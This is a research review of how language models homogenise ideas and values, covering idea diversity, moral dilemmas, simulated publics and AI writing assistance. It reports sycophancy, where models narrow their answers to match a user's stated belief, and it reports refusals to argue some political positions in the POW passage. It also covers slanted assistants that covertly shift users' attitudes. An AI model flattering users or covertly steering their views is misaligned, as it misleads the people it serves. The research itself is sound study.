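Individually, the models were about as original as the people, slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the other. But on every test, the models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were. Wenger and Kenett checked whether the models' style explained this similarity by comparing only one-word uses for objects. The gap narrowed but remained, with variability at 0.850 for people and 0.708 for models.

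Switching developers made little difference. Five models from Meta's Llama family had an average distance of 0.441 on the object test, compared with 0.445 for models from different companies. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and seven is a small sample. Still, the differences between people and models were very large, at 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. *IDEAFix* (2026) found a similar pattern in design problems, where models from several providers all leaned heavily towards digital and technological solutions. A planner who asks a second chatbot about an empty school may get another perspective, but these results give little reason to expect one.

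The most likely explanation is that the models learn from much the same material. Wenger notes in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) that most developers rely on text scraped from the internet, so "they're all trained on roughly the same data". *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds that developers also use similar designs, training objectives and fine-tuning methods. Fortier and colleagues' results for base models are consistent with this. Models from three developers all compared doubt most often to a shadow and language most often to a bridge, although they split between a river and a thief for time.

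Developers also train models on other models' answers. Jiang and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the similarity between models, but couldn't test it because most companies keep their training data secret. In one documented case, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on answers from two Chinese models, and the chat version was also trained on answers from several OpenAI models. If many developers do the same, different models may favour the same ideas even though no developer chose them.

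### What separate people bring

A group of people often produces more varied ideas than a language model, even though the model has read far more than any of them. Deng and colleagues attribute this to knowledge partitioning, their term for the way knowledge is divided among people. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might think of an app that plans hikes around bird migration, while a software engineer might think of something else entirely. A model lacks this division because pre-training merges everyone's knowledge into one distribution, and every new chat starts from that distribution.

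The formula for distinct options can show what the merging costs. If person *j* thinks of use *i* with probability $p_{ij}$, the expected number of different uses is

$$\sum_i \Bigl[1-\prod_j (1-p_{ij})\Bigr]$$

If 20 people would each always propose a different use for the school, every use has a probability of 5% averaged over the group, just as it did with the model that was equally likely to suggest each one. But the 20 people produce all 20 uses, while 20 users of the model would produce 12.8 on average. More generally, people with different leanings can be expected to produce at least as many distinct uses as the same number of people who all share the group's average leaning. A model could therefore be perfectly representative of what people think and still narrow what a group comes up with.

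Deng and colleagues measured partitioning using only the first fitness idea from each person or model session, which no earlier idea could have influenced. On average, the first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 of 28 categories, while those of ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7. Giving each session a different persona closed most of the gap, which supports their explanation.

After the first idea, people and the model were equally slow to reach new categories, at about a third of the fastest possible rate. Deng and colleagues attribute this to fixation, in which one's own earlier ideas act as an anchor. Everything a model has written in a chat feeds into what it writes next, so after suggesting a smart device with progress tracking, it is more likely to suggest other devices with sensors and tracking.

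Someone else's idea can have the same effect on a person. Research reviewed by Deng and colleagues suggests that an example brings related ideas to mind while making others harder to recall, and that people borrow from examples without noticing. Product developers who saw existing products came up with fewer and less novel ideas. In another experiment, people borrowed from examples even after being told not to. Experts seem especially prone to fixating on examples, so a planner's experience may offer less protection than it seems to.

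Anchoring makes people's ideas more alike when a model's first suggestions are concentrated on a few options. In the example above, 62% of planners would see housing first, and their own later ideas would tend to stay near housing. If the model gave every planner a different first suggestion, each would stay near a different idea, and the office as a whole might lose no variety. It is less clear how strong this pull is in practice. It was slight in Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, so anchoring may matter less than plain copying.

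### Are newer models less narrow?

Researchers led by the University of Copenhagen found that newer models do give a wider range of information. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025. They used 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, then split the answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. Their score is the effective number of claims,

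$$D = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of claims in group *i*. If 20 claims are equally common, the score is 20. If one has a share of 0.62 and the other nineteen have 0.02 each, it is about 6.

Scores rose over the three years in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest increases in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. But every system scored below a simple web search, for which the researchers collected up to 40 pages per topic. GPT-5, the best system, scored 2,621, about 16% below search's 3,110. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) gives the shortfall as nearly 19%, which is search's lead over GPT-5.) The true gap is probably wider, because a search can find more than 40 pages. But few people read that many, so the comparison better reflects what a whole population of searchers could come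 across than what any one of them would.

Larger models gave a narrower range of claims than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more. Models gave a wider range when they could draw on web pages, especially on topics with more varied search results, such as those about the United States.

Claims about the world also differ from ideas about what to do. A model could know more than its predecessor about clinics, nurseries and workshops and still make housing its first suggestion. The evidence on whether newer models' ideas are more diverse is mixed. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models' product ideas were more diverse than older models'. But the 15 newer models tested by Schaeffer and colleagues repeated themselves about as much as those in *Artificial Hivemind*, with an average similarity of 0.805 among each model's answers.

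When Deng and colleagues repeated their fitness experiment with a much newer OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-sol, the first ideas from ten sessions covered only 4.2 categories, about half as many as GPT-4o's. They suspect that later training increasingly steers models towards a single preferred answer. One product task can't establish a trend, but narrower first ideas would matter because people are most likely to anchor on the first ideas they receive.

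## Which values and considerations do the models leave out?

When language models judge a moral dilemma, they focus on the values people mention most often and leave out many of the rarer ones. They leave out less when asked to list what matters instead of giving a verdict.

### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters left 51,776 verdicts, about 32 per dilemma, each with a reason. Models have probably read that forum in training, so the researchers reworded the dilemmas and kept only those that a model no longer recognised. They asked ten models for verdicts and reasons, querying each model once for every human verdict.

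OpenAI's models matched commenters' verdicts most closely, but the average gap was still about 25 percentage points, as when 70% of commenters call an action acceptable and a model does so in 95% of its answers. Pooling answers from all the models reduced the average gap to 22 points. Models came close to people's verdicts where nearly all commenters agreed. In the most divisive dilemmas, where commenters split almost evenly, the gap was about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the pool, and the models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

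To compare the reasons, Russo and colleagues used a classifier to identify the values in each one and grouped those values into 60 kinds. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but used them in very different proportions.

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
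| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Each group's ten most common values | 81.6% | 35.2% |

They also measured how evenly the mentions in each dilemma were spread, using normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of mentions that go to value *i*, and *K* is the number of values. Suppose an argument about closing a school could involve four values: fairness, thrift, community and safety. The score is 1 if each gets a quarter of the mentions and 0 if people mention only fairness. If fairness gets 85% and the others get 5% each, the score is 0.42 even though all four values appear, so a low score can mean that people neglect some values without omitting them.

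People's reasons scored 0.57 on average and the models' scored 0.46, with a wider gap in divisive dilemmas. The average gap is smaller than you might expect from the top-ten shares, probably because a single dilemma raises only some of the 60 values, even for people.

The models neglected inclusivity the most, which appeared 41% more often in people's reasons than in the models'. Convenience (19%), communication (16%), protection (14%) and prosperity (12%) came next, and child welfare was also among the ten most neglected values. These percentages look too small to fit the table, where values outside the top ten get 65% of people's mentions and only 18% of the models', a share about 3.5 times as large among people. The percentages may compare raw counts, which would make the difference look smaller if the models named more values in each reason. The order of the neglected values is therefore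 more informative than the percentages.

### Putting the missing values back

Russo and colleagues address this with a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. It estimates how often people invoke each of the 60 values on a given topic. For every query, it draws a few values at random according to those frequencies, gives each a weight, and tells the model to judge the dilemma by them. One query might stress honesty and harmony and the next child welfare, so the model's answers start from different values, as different commenters' do.

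This cut the average gap in verdicts from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 in divisive dilemmas. The top ten values' share of the models' mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%, about two-thirds of the way to people's 35.2%. The models' entropy rose to 0.52, closing a little over half of the entropy gap with people.

So the models can reason from the neglected values when a prompt supplies them. But the frequencies came from all the commenters' reasons in the dataset, including those on the test dilemmas, and a planner with a new problem has no such list. A vaguer prompt may not help much either. When the researchers built the profiles from six broad moral foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty, the verdicts matched people's no better than before.

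### Which values win

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, five American and five Chinese, five multiple-choice questions about each of 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. Every question offered four actions, each written to express a different one of ten basic values, such as security, tradition, power or benevolence. The researchers then compared how often each model chose each value. The correlation was 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern. Among 47 American participants, the correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

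Part of that contrast comes from the method. Each person answered only about 107 scenarios, so the rate for any one value could be off by 15 percentage points. People also gave the same answer only 69% of the time when a question was repeated. This random error makes people look more different from one another than they are. Two models can also have the same overall profile but disagree about particular dilemmas.

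The models' average profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the people's average, so on this test the models rank values much as the average person does. But they lack the variety of rankings found among individuals.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines which values take priority in everyday advice. The researchers used 5,728 dilemmas, each with two options, from Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and advice for men and women. GPT-4o labelled the main value behind each option, such as fulfilment for moving to a city and stability for staying in a small town. The researchers sorted these values into four groups and counted how often three models picked options from each group when they had to choose.

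Benevolence and connection won least often in all three models. Exploration and growth, a group that includes autonomy, won significantly more often. Growth won more often in career advice than in the women's forum, while security won less often.

This result is odd given the table above, where care and compassion are among the models' top values. Perhaps a model can mention care often and still advise against the caring option. But Chen and colleagues had no human choices for comparison, so they can't show that people would have chosen differently. Someone who asks strangers whether to end a friendship may well have good reasons to end it.

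### Standing in for the public

A council might also ask a model to imagine how different residents would react to a plan. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tested something close to this in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026). They used records of 1,991 Chilean adults who had each made 20 choices, each between two policy proposals. They gave nine open models each person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, then asked the models to make the same choices on that person's behalf.

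The researchers used the choices to place people and proposals on a two-dimensional map and compared how widely the real and simulated people were spread. The variance among simulated Chileans was only 0.4% to 6.2% of the variance among real Chileans. With three of the models and data from France and Brazil, it was 2.5% to 10.5%.

The models also predicted individuals' choices poorly. In Chile, they matched the real person's choice 51% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a smaller set of choices, always picking the proposal that was more popular overall was more accurate than any model. Across the three countries, swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12% to 31% of the models' choices. When the prompt explained which end of the political scale was left and which was right, one model reproduced the left-right divide more accurately, but its simulated people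 were still too alike.

Some of this compression was inevitable, because the models were given only each resident's age, sex and politics, and people who share all three can want very different things. More detailed descriptions might produce more varied residents. Still, the results give planners little reason to consult a model's imagined residents instead of real ones.

### Is the agreement a fault?

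Models might agree on an answer because it is good advice. In one of Huang and colleagues' questions, a parent learns that their ex-partner plans to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house for a bouncy castle. The parent could insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting about what the two had agreed, focus on the child's enjoyment, or remind him of family traditions. Many sensible advisers would recommend the meeting. Two models wrote these four actions to fit particular values, whether or not the actions were good advice, so models may pass over some values only because the actions written for them are worse.

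In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) made this less likely by having doctors vet every case. The doctors rejected 60 of 110 drafts, leaving 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Twelve models and 25 American physicians then chose between the recommendations, and the researchers estimated how much weight each gave to autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice.

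In this study, the models' value profiles differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did, with an average divergence of 0.10 compared with 0.11, where 0 means identical. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate difference in how much the two groups varied. Four models gave autonomy a weight of only 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group, so the strong emphasis on autonomy in the Reddit dilemmas doesn't carry over to medicine for every model.

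Yet each model's own recommendations rarely varied. When the researchers asked every model about each case ten times, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases, even though no more than 70% of physicians chose the same option in 24 of the 50 cases. The instruction to choose one option wasn't the main cause, because about 99% of responses still recommended one after the researchers removed it. One doctor would probably be consistent too, but a patient can seek a second doctor's opinion, while many patients may get advice from the same model.

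Safety training could also explain why some views are missing. *POW* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for views that combined right-wing economics with social liberalism. The results don't distinguish refusal, which would point to training, from inability, which might have other causes. However, Meta's Llama models covered a wider range of political positions with each version from the second to the fourth.

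### One verdict or the whole range

Much of this evidence concerns a single verdict or choice, which is a poor test of what a model can offer someone looking for options. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates two goals that are easy to confuse. A model has Overton pluralism if it gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that count as acceptable in public debate. A model has distributional pluralism if its answers occur in the same proportions as a population's. (The paper also describes steerable pluralism, the ability to adopt a requested perspective, which Kim and colleagues studied.)

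Suppose half of a town's residents want an empty school turned into housing, 30% want a park and 20% want a preschool. A model that explains all three uses every time but always recommends housing has Overton pluralism but not distributional pluralism. A model that names one use per answer, each as often as residents favor it, has distributional pluralism but not Overton pluralism. The first model is more helpful for finding options, because a planner who asks the second one once hears of only one use.

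More variety isn't always better on either measure. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a model's answers should vary little where people agree, and that a long list of views doesn't prove much unless people hold them.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that much of the variety that models seem to lose in training reappears within longer answers, each covering what several of the base model's answers would have said. If so, comparing whole answers, as many studies of training do, overstates the loss for someone who reads a long answer carefully. Someone who wants only a recommendation would benefit little from the variety within a long answer.

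The medical study fits this account. In their explanations, the models mentioned on average 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides of each dilemma equally, before repeatedly recommending the same option.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) show that models cover more considerations when asked to list what a good answer should contain than when asked simply to answer. They reanalysed *MoReBench* (2025), a test in which experts list what a good answer to a moral dilemma should contain. In 100 cases, ordinary written answers from three leading models covered 68% to 72% of the experts' points, weighted by importance. When asked to write such a list, the models covered 84% to 89%. Four much smaller models improved even more, from 53–58% to 81–86%. The models could evidently identify many considerations that they left out of their ordinary answers.

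The models' lists also contained points the experts had missed. Across 11 models and 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points found only in a model's list and 2,542 found only in the experts'. But many of the models' extra points were advice on how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions. The experts more often had unique points about effects on institutions and the public, and about careers, money and reputation, while the models had more about dignity and deception. Missing effects on institutions and the public would be bad in policy work, but these dilemmas weren't policy problems. The counts also depend on a language model's judgment of which points matched.

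### Do people find their own views in the answers?

An expert's list may itself leave out what ordinary people care about. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, therefore asked 1,208 Americans to rate answers from eight models to 60 contested questions. Each participant answered three of the questions, rated how well the models' answers represented their view, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with distinct viewpoints. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5, or "mostly represented". The score for a question is

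$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{viewpoints covered}}{\text{viewpoints found}}$$

On gun control, for example, participants held six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, stricter laws and a compromise that affirmed gun rights, would score 0.33. If each view were weighted by how many participants held it, the same answer would score about 0.66, because 61% favoured stricter laws.

The models' average coverage scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Together, the eight models scored 0.69, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of them covered it. Consulting several models would therefore help but would still miss almost a third of the viewpoints.

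These scores are much lower than Zhu and Lazar's, partly because the test is stricter. People may not feel mostly represented by an answer that gives their view one fair sentence among five others. A model that scores 0.4 may therefore have mentioned more than 40% of the viewpoints, but the score still suggests that many people would not recognise their own position in what a planner reads.

An answer can sound neutral and still leave out viewpoints. Among seven models, those that people had judged less politically slanted tended to cover slightly fewer viewpoints, perhaps because a bland centrist answer can avoid seeming biased by leaving views out. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, covered the most viewpoints on the political questions despite ranking among the most slanted.

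*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) objects that coverage scores of this kind don't identify which topics are missing. A council would need to know whether a model tends to overlook, say, disabled residents or future pupils, which an average over 60 questions can't show.

Coverage also depends on what users reveal about themselves. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) broke people's real responses into separate claims and checked how many of them the models' answers included. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's belief, which the paper attributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A planner who mentions a preference for housing before asking about an empty school may therefore get a narrower answer.

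## Does AI assistance narrow what people consider when values are at stake?

Users of a model that neglects some values won't necessarily neglect them too, since they have values of their own and can ignore its suggestions. In experiments, though, people who write argumentative essays with a model collectively make somewhat fewer distinct points. The evidence for narrowing is weaker when people discuss a dilemma with a model and then write their own advice. Other experiments test only whether a model can change people's minds, which is steering rather than narrowing. None of these studies gave people a policy problem and counted the options they considered, so they are better evidence about considerations than about options.

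### Argumentative essays

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 freelance writers to write short opinion essays on questions such as what is most important for students to learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. When using a model, the writer could press a key to see five suggested continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. Neither model had instructions to take a side.

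Writers accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time, and the models supplied roughly a third of the text. To compare content, the researchers had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points. Essays contained about seven points each, with or without help. The researchers then pooled the points from each set of 100 essays, merged those with similar wording and counted how many remained. At one similarity threshold, 94.1% of the points in the unaided essays were distinct, compared with 92.7% for GPT-3 and 87.7% for InstructGPT. With almost 700 points in each pool, InstructGPT's users made about 44 fewer distinct points than the unaided writers. At other thresholds, the gap was between 3 and 5 percentage points.

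Individual writers made as many points as before, but the group as a whole made fewer distinct ones, as in the experiments on stories and products. This loss of variety came mainly from the text InstructGPT supplied. The passages people wrote themselves were no less diverse, which suggests that the writers were adopting the model's points more than changing their own. GPT-3 supplied as much text without a significant loss, which fits the evidence that further training can narrow a model's answers.

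However, the count depends on shared wording, which can be a poor guide to whether two points agree. It also misses reasons that people considered but left out of their essays.

*The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) found that argumentative essays on the same topic were less diverse when ChatGPT did most of the writing than when people did most or all of it.

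*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports a partly contrary result from 6,875 essays. AI revision made the essays more alike in some aspects of their structure, but more varied in how much they drew on several perspectives. This wider spread of scores doesn't show that the essays as a group contained more perspectives. The study also didn't cover students working back and forth with a model.

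### From having ideas to judging them

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how people write with an AI assistant. They asked 19 people to write their opinion on whether social media is good for society. The assistant, built on GPT-3, suggested a continuation whenever a writer paused for about two seconds. The researchers had instructed it to be either positive or critical about social media, without telling the participants. Immediately after each session, they replayed it and asked the writer what they had been thinking at each step.

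In this study, suggestions often arrived before participants had finished searching their memory for something to say, the step that theories of writing usually assume comes first. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. Participants then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort than thinking of an alternative. Their standard for accepting one was low. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

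After accepting an idea, participants added examples from their own lives, so it came to feel like theirs. Even a rejected suggestion could set the topic, because some participants then argued against it. Most felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch. The experiment's main finding was that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of what its users wrote. Across all topics, when a topic's share of the suggestions was 10 percentage points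 higher, its share of the essays was about 6.4 points higher.

The suggested topics also carried over into what people wrote themselves. For each additional suggestion on a topic, participants wrote about two more words of their own on it. Some of this correlation probably runs the other way, because the assistant continued what people had already typed, so someone writing about addiction would see more suggestions about it. The comparison between groups avoids this problem because people received their assistant at random. Compared with unaided writers, users of the critical assistant wrote more about harms, and users of the positive one wrote more about benefits.

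Bhat and colleagues also conclude that people writing with AI covered a narrower set of topics. They base this on a map that places sentences with similar embeddings close together. Unaided writers' sentences are scattered across the map, while those from each assistant's users cluster towards one side. Such maps are good at showing which sentences are similar but can distort how wide a range a group covers, and the researchers didn't support the map with a diversity score.

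The assistants' bias makes the result harder to interpret. An essay arguing that social media is harmful will leave out most of its benefits, whoever writes it, so if the critical assistant persuaded people to write more critical essays, their topics would narrow as a side effect. Together, the essays written with the two assistants also covered both the benefits and the harms, even though each writer mostly saw suggestions about one or the other.

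### Talking a dilemma over

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested assistants instructed not to take a side. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to accept a better-paid job in another city when one's partner would rather stay. Everyone wrote about the first and third dilemmas without AI. Before writing about the second, 150 of them spent up to ten minutes talking with a 2025 or 2026 version of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. The researchers prompted the models to help people reason without recommending anything, and didn't name any values in the prompt.

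After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled people with various values. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating, so that the scores showed which values mattered more to that person than others, and combined them as

$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4O + 3E}{7} - \frac{5C + 5T}{10}$$

Here *O* is openness to change, *E* is self-enhancement (achievement and power), *C* is conservation (security, tradition and conformity) and *T* is concern for others. Each is weighted by the number of questions about it. A score of zero means a person gives equal importance to personal and social values.

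Compared with reading the fixed list, talking with a model raised personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, the difference had shrunk to less than 0.1 points. But someone who decides during or just after the conversation would do so before the shift fades.

All three companies' models moved people in the same direction. The shift seems to match the models' own preference for autonomy and growth over connection only loosely, because most of it came from self-enhancement, whereas autonomy belongs under openness to change, and people's ratings of their concern for others barely fell in absolute terms. Some of the effect may come from the extra time people spent thinking about the dilemma, since the conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the list.

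Rahman and colleagues separately measured whether people became more alike, since a shift in the average doesn't show that. They split each person's set of values into a direction (which values came out on top) and a magnitude (how far those values stood above the rest). They found no sign that people's directions converged, either straight after the conversation or later. Differences in magnitude didn't shrink until the third dilemma, when they had fallen by 39% of their starting level relative to the control group.

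Two participants who disagreed about whether career or family comes first would therefore probably still disagree, but their preferences might have become more similar in strength. This result is hard to explain because it appeared only after the average shift had faded. It also came partly from the control group, where the overall spread of values rose by 11.5%, while it fell by 8% to 22% in the conversation groups.

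Different people's advice did not become more alike either. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but the advice of those who had talked with a model was about as varied as the control group's. The variety probably came from the participants, because one model's replies to different people about the same dilemma were more alike (similarity of 0.88 to 0.90) than the messages people typed (0.49 to 0.56).

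However, the control group had also read AI-written text, and everyone with the same dilemma had read the same text. If reading it made their advice more alike, conversations could have had the same effect without the groups differing. The study therefore suggests that talking with a model homogenises advice no more than reading its considerations does, but it can't show how either compares with having no AI. The researchers acknowledge that, with only 50 people in each group, they could also have missed a moderate change in diversity.

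One sign of narrowing appeared within each person's advice. After people talked with ChatGPT, the sentences in their advice were closer to one another in meaning, although the advice was no shorter. The results for Claude and Gemini were in the same direction but weren't statistically significant. People may have weighed fewer considerations, or they may have connected the same number more closely. This effect had also disappeared by the third dilemma.

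### Assistants that take a side

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, on whether biased suggestions change what people believe as well as what they write. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with an autocomplete tool that favoured testing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the tool's users ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than unaided writers did. The shift occurred even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the tool's suggestions. Another group read the tool's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect.

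In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance so they could track how far each person moved. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, those who had the assistant moved towards its position, while unaided writers didn't. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions found them "reasonable and balanced".

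Warnings can work in other settings. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing that a chatbot was intended to persuade reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues tested. People may find it easier to resist a chatbot's argument than one they have already included in their own writing.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues write that attitudes "converged towards the AI's position", meaning that the average attitude moved towards it. The phrase is easy to misread as homogenisation, but people can move towards a position and still differ from one another as much as before.

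Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave GPT-4o either a duty-based moral outlook, in which some acts are wrong whatever good they do, or an outcome-based one, in which the best act is whatever produces the most well-being overall. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one version and then gave their own verdict on each. Each dilemma involved harming someone. In half, the harm produced a greater benefit, so the two outlooks supported different verdicts. In the rest, both outlooks counted against the harm.

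This design gives every participant two scores. If a person rejects a share $R_b$ of the harms that bring a greater benefit and a share $R_n$ of those that don't, the scores are

$$\text{outcomes} = R_n - R_b, \qquad \text{duty} = \frac{R_b}{1 - (R_n - R_b)}$$

Someone who rejects 90% of the harms that bring no greater benefit and 60% of the harms that bring one would score 0.3 on outcomes and 0.86 on duty. A person can score high or low on both, so moving towards one outlook need not mean moving away from the other.

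In the first study (124 participants), the two groups started with similar scores. After the discussions, users of the duty-based model scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on duty than users of the outcome-based model, who scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on outcomes. Two weeks later, the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. These effects were more persistent than many persuasive effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, the effect of a conversation with a persuasive AI fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 by a later follow-up. But participants in the moral study judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have just remembered the model's arguments about them.

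The second study, with 274 people, included a group who used no model. Compared with that group, users of the duty-based model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on duty and 0.75 lower on outcomes. Users of the outcome-based model scored 0.67 higher on outcomes, with no clear difference on duty.

Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the models hadn't discussed. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the duty-based model's effect on duty scores lowered agreement with the policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, a statistically significant effect for ten of them, including both free choice on abortion and the torture of terrorists. The outcome-based model had no significant effect of this kind. Since every proposal was for a new policy, the duty-based model may have made people warier of change in general. Participants still had all 11 proposals in front of them, so the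 model clearly steered their views without narrowing their options.

### When does a shared push reduce diversity?

Steering can also make people more alike, depending on how it works. If an assistant moves everyone half a point in the same direction, the average changes but the differences between people stay the same. If it moves everyone the same fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards its position, those who start furthest away move the most, and the standard deviation of opinions falls from $\sigma$ to $(1-\lambda)\sigma$.

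Suppose opinions on a five-point scale have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and an assistant moves everyone a quarter of the way towards its own position of 5. The average rises by half a point, roughly the shift Williams-Ceci and colleagues found, and the standard deviation falls to 0.9.

Now suppose that half the people, chosen at random, use an assistant with position *a*, and the other half use one with position *b*. The variance of everyone's opinions, which is the square of the standard deviation, becomes

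$$(1-\lambda)^2\sigma^2 + \frac{\lambda^2(a-b)^2}{4}$$

The first term is the remaining disagreement within each half, and the second is the gap the assistants create between the halves. With positions of 1 and 5, the average stays at 3 and the standard deviation is 1.03, which is more than with one assistant but less than the original 1.2. If people had mostly agreed at the start, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same two assistants would raise it to about 0.63. Opposed assistants can therefore increase diversity or reduce it. They always increase it if each one moves all its users by the same amount in its own direction.

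A change in the average can't distinguish these cases, but Lyu and colleagues also report standard deviations. The table gives the scores from their second study, on a scale where 0 is the average for all participants.

| Group | Duty: average | Duty: standard deviation | Outcomes: average | Outcomes: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | −0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Duty-based model | 0.45 | 0.82 | −0.59 | 0.82 |
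| Outcome-based model | −0.28 | 1.20 | 0.62 | 1.04 |

Neither model made its users more alike. Users of the outcome-based model differed more than people without a model, perhaps because some accepted its reasoning and others resisted it. When the two models' users are combined, the standard deviation is about 1.1 on both scores, compared with about 0.8 for people who used no model. By this measure, two models with opposed outlooks made the population more diverse. But the measure covers only two scores, and people can differ more on both even if they all overlook the same affected group.

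The two models also had to be instructed to disagree. The three commercial models that Rahman and colleagues tested all moved people's values in nearly the same direction. If that is typical, people who choose different companies' assistants won't get the opposing pushes that raised diversity here.

### What do biased assistants reveal about ordinary ones?

Bhat et al., Williams-Ceci et al. and Lyu et al. all used deliberately slanted assistants, so the size of their effects is a better guide to what a company or government could do on purpose than to what usually happens. An ordinary chatbot asked about standardised testing may well give both sides, or agree with whatever the user seems to think. Bhat et al. chose opinionated assistants as an extreme case, to make the process easier to see.

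The process probably carries over to tools without a slant. An unslanted autocomplete tool can still interrupt people before they have finished thinking, and judging its suggestion is still easier than coming up with something else. InstructGPT had no assigned position, yet its users made fewer distinct points as a group. A chatbot that waits for a question interrupts less, and people can form their own view before they open it.

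Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied ordinary versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. In their main study, 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on three political proposals as a rating, notes and a paragraph. A model then wrote its own paragraph based on the participant's rating, notes or paragraph, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without being told who or what had written them.

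With AI, writers seemed more alike on 22 of 29 attributes. The standard deviation of their perceived confidence, for example, fell from 24.1 to 20.5 on a 100-point scale, largely because the models made hesitant writers sound more confident. But their political opinions seemed more extreme by 4.5 points out of 100. Two people on opposite sides of an issue could therefore sound more alike yet appear to disagree more.

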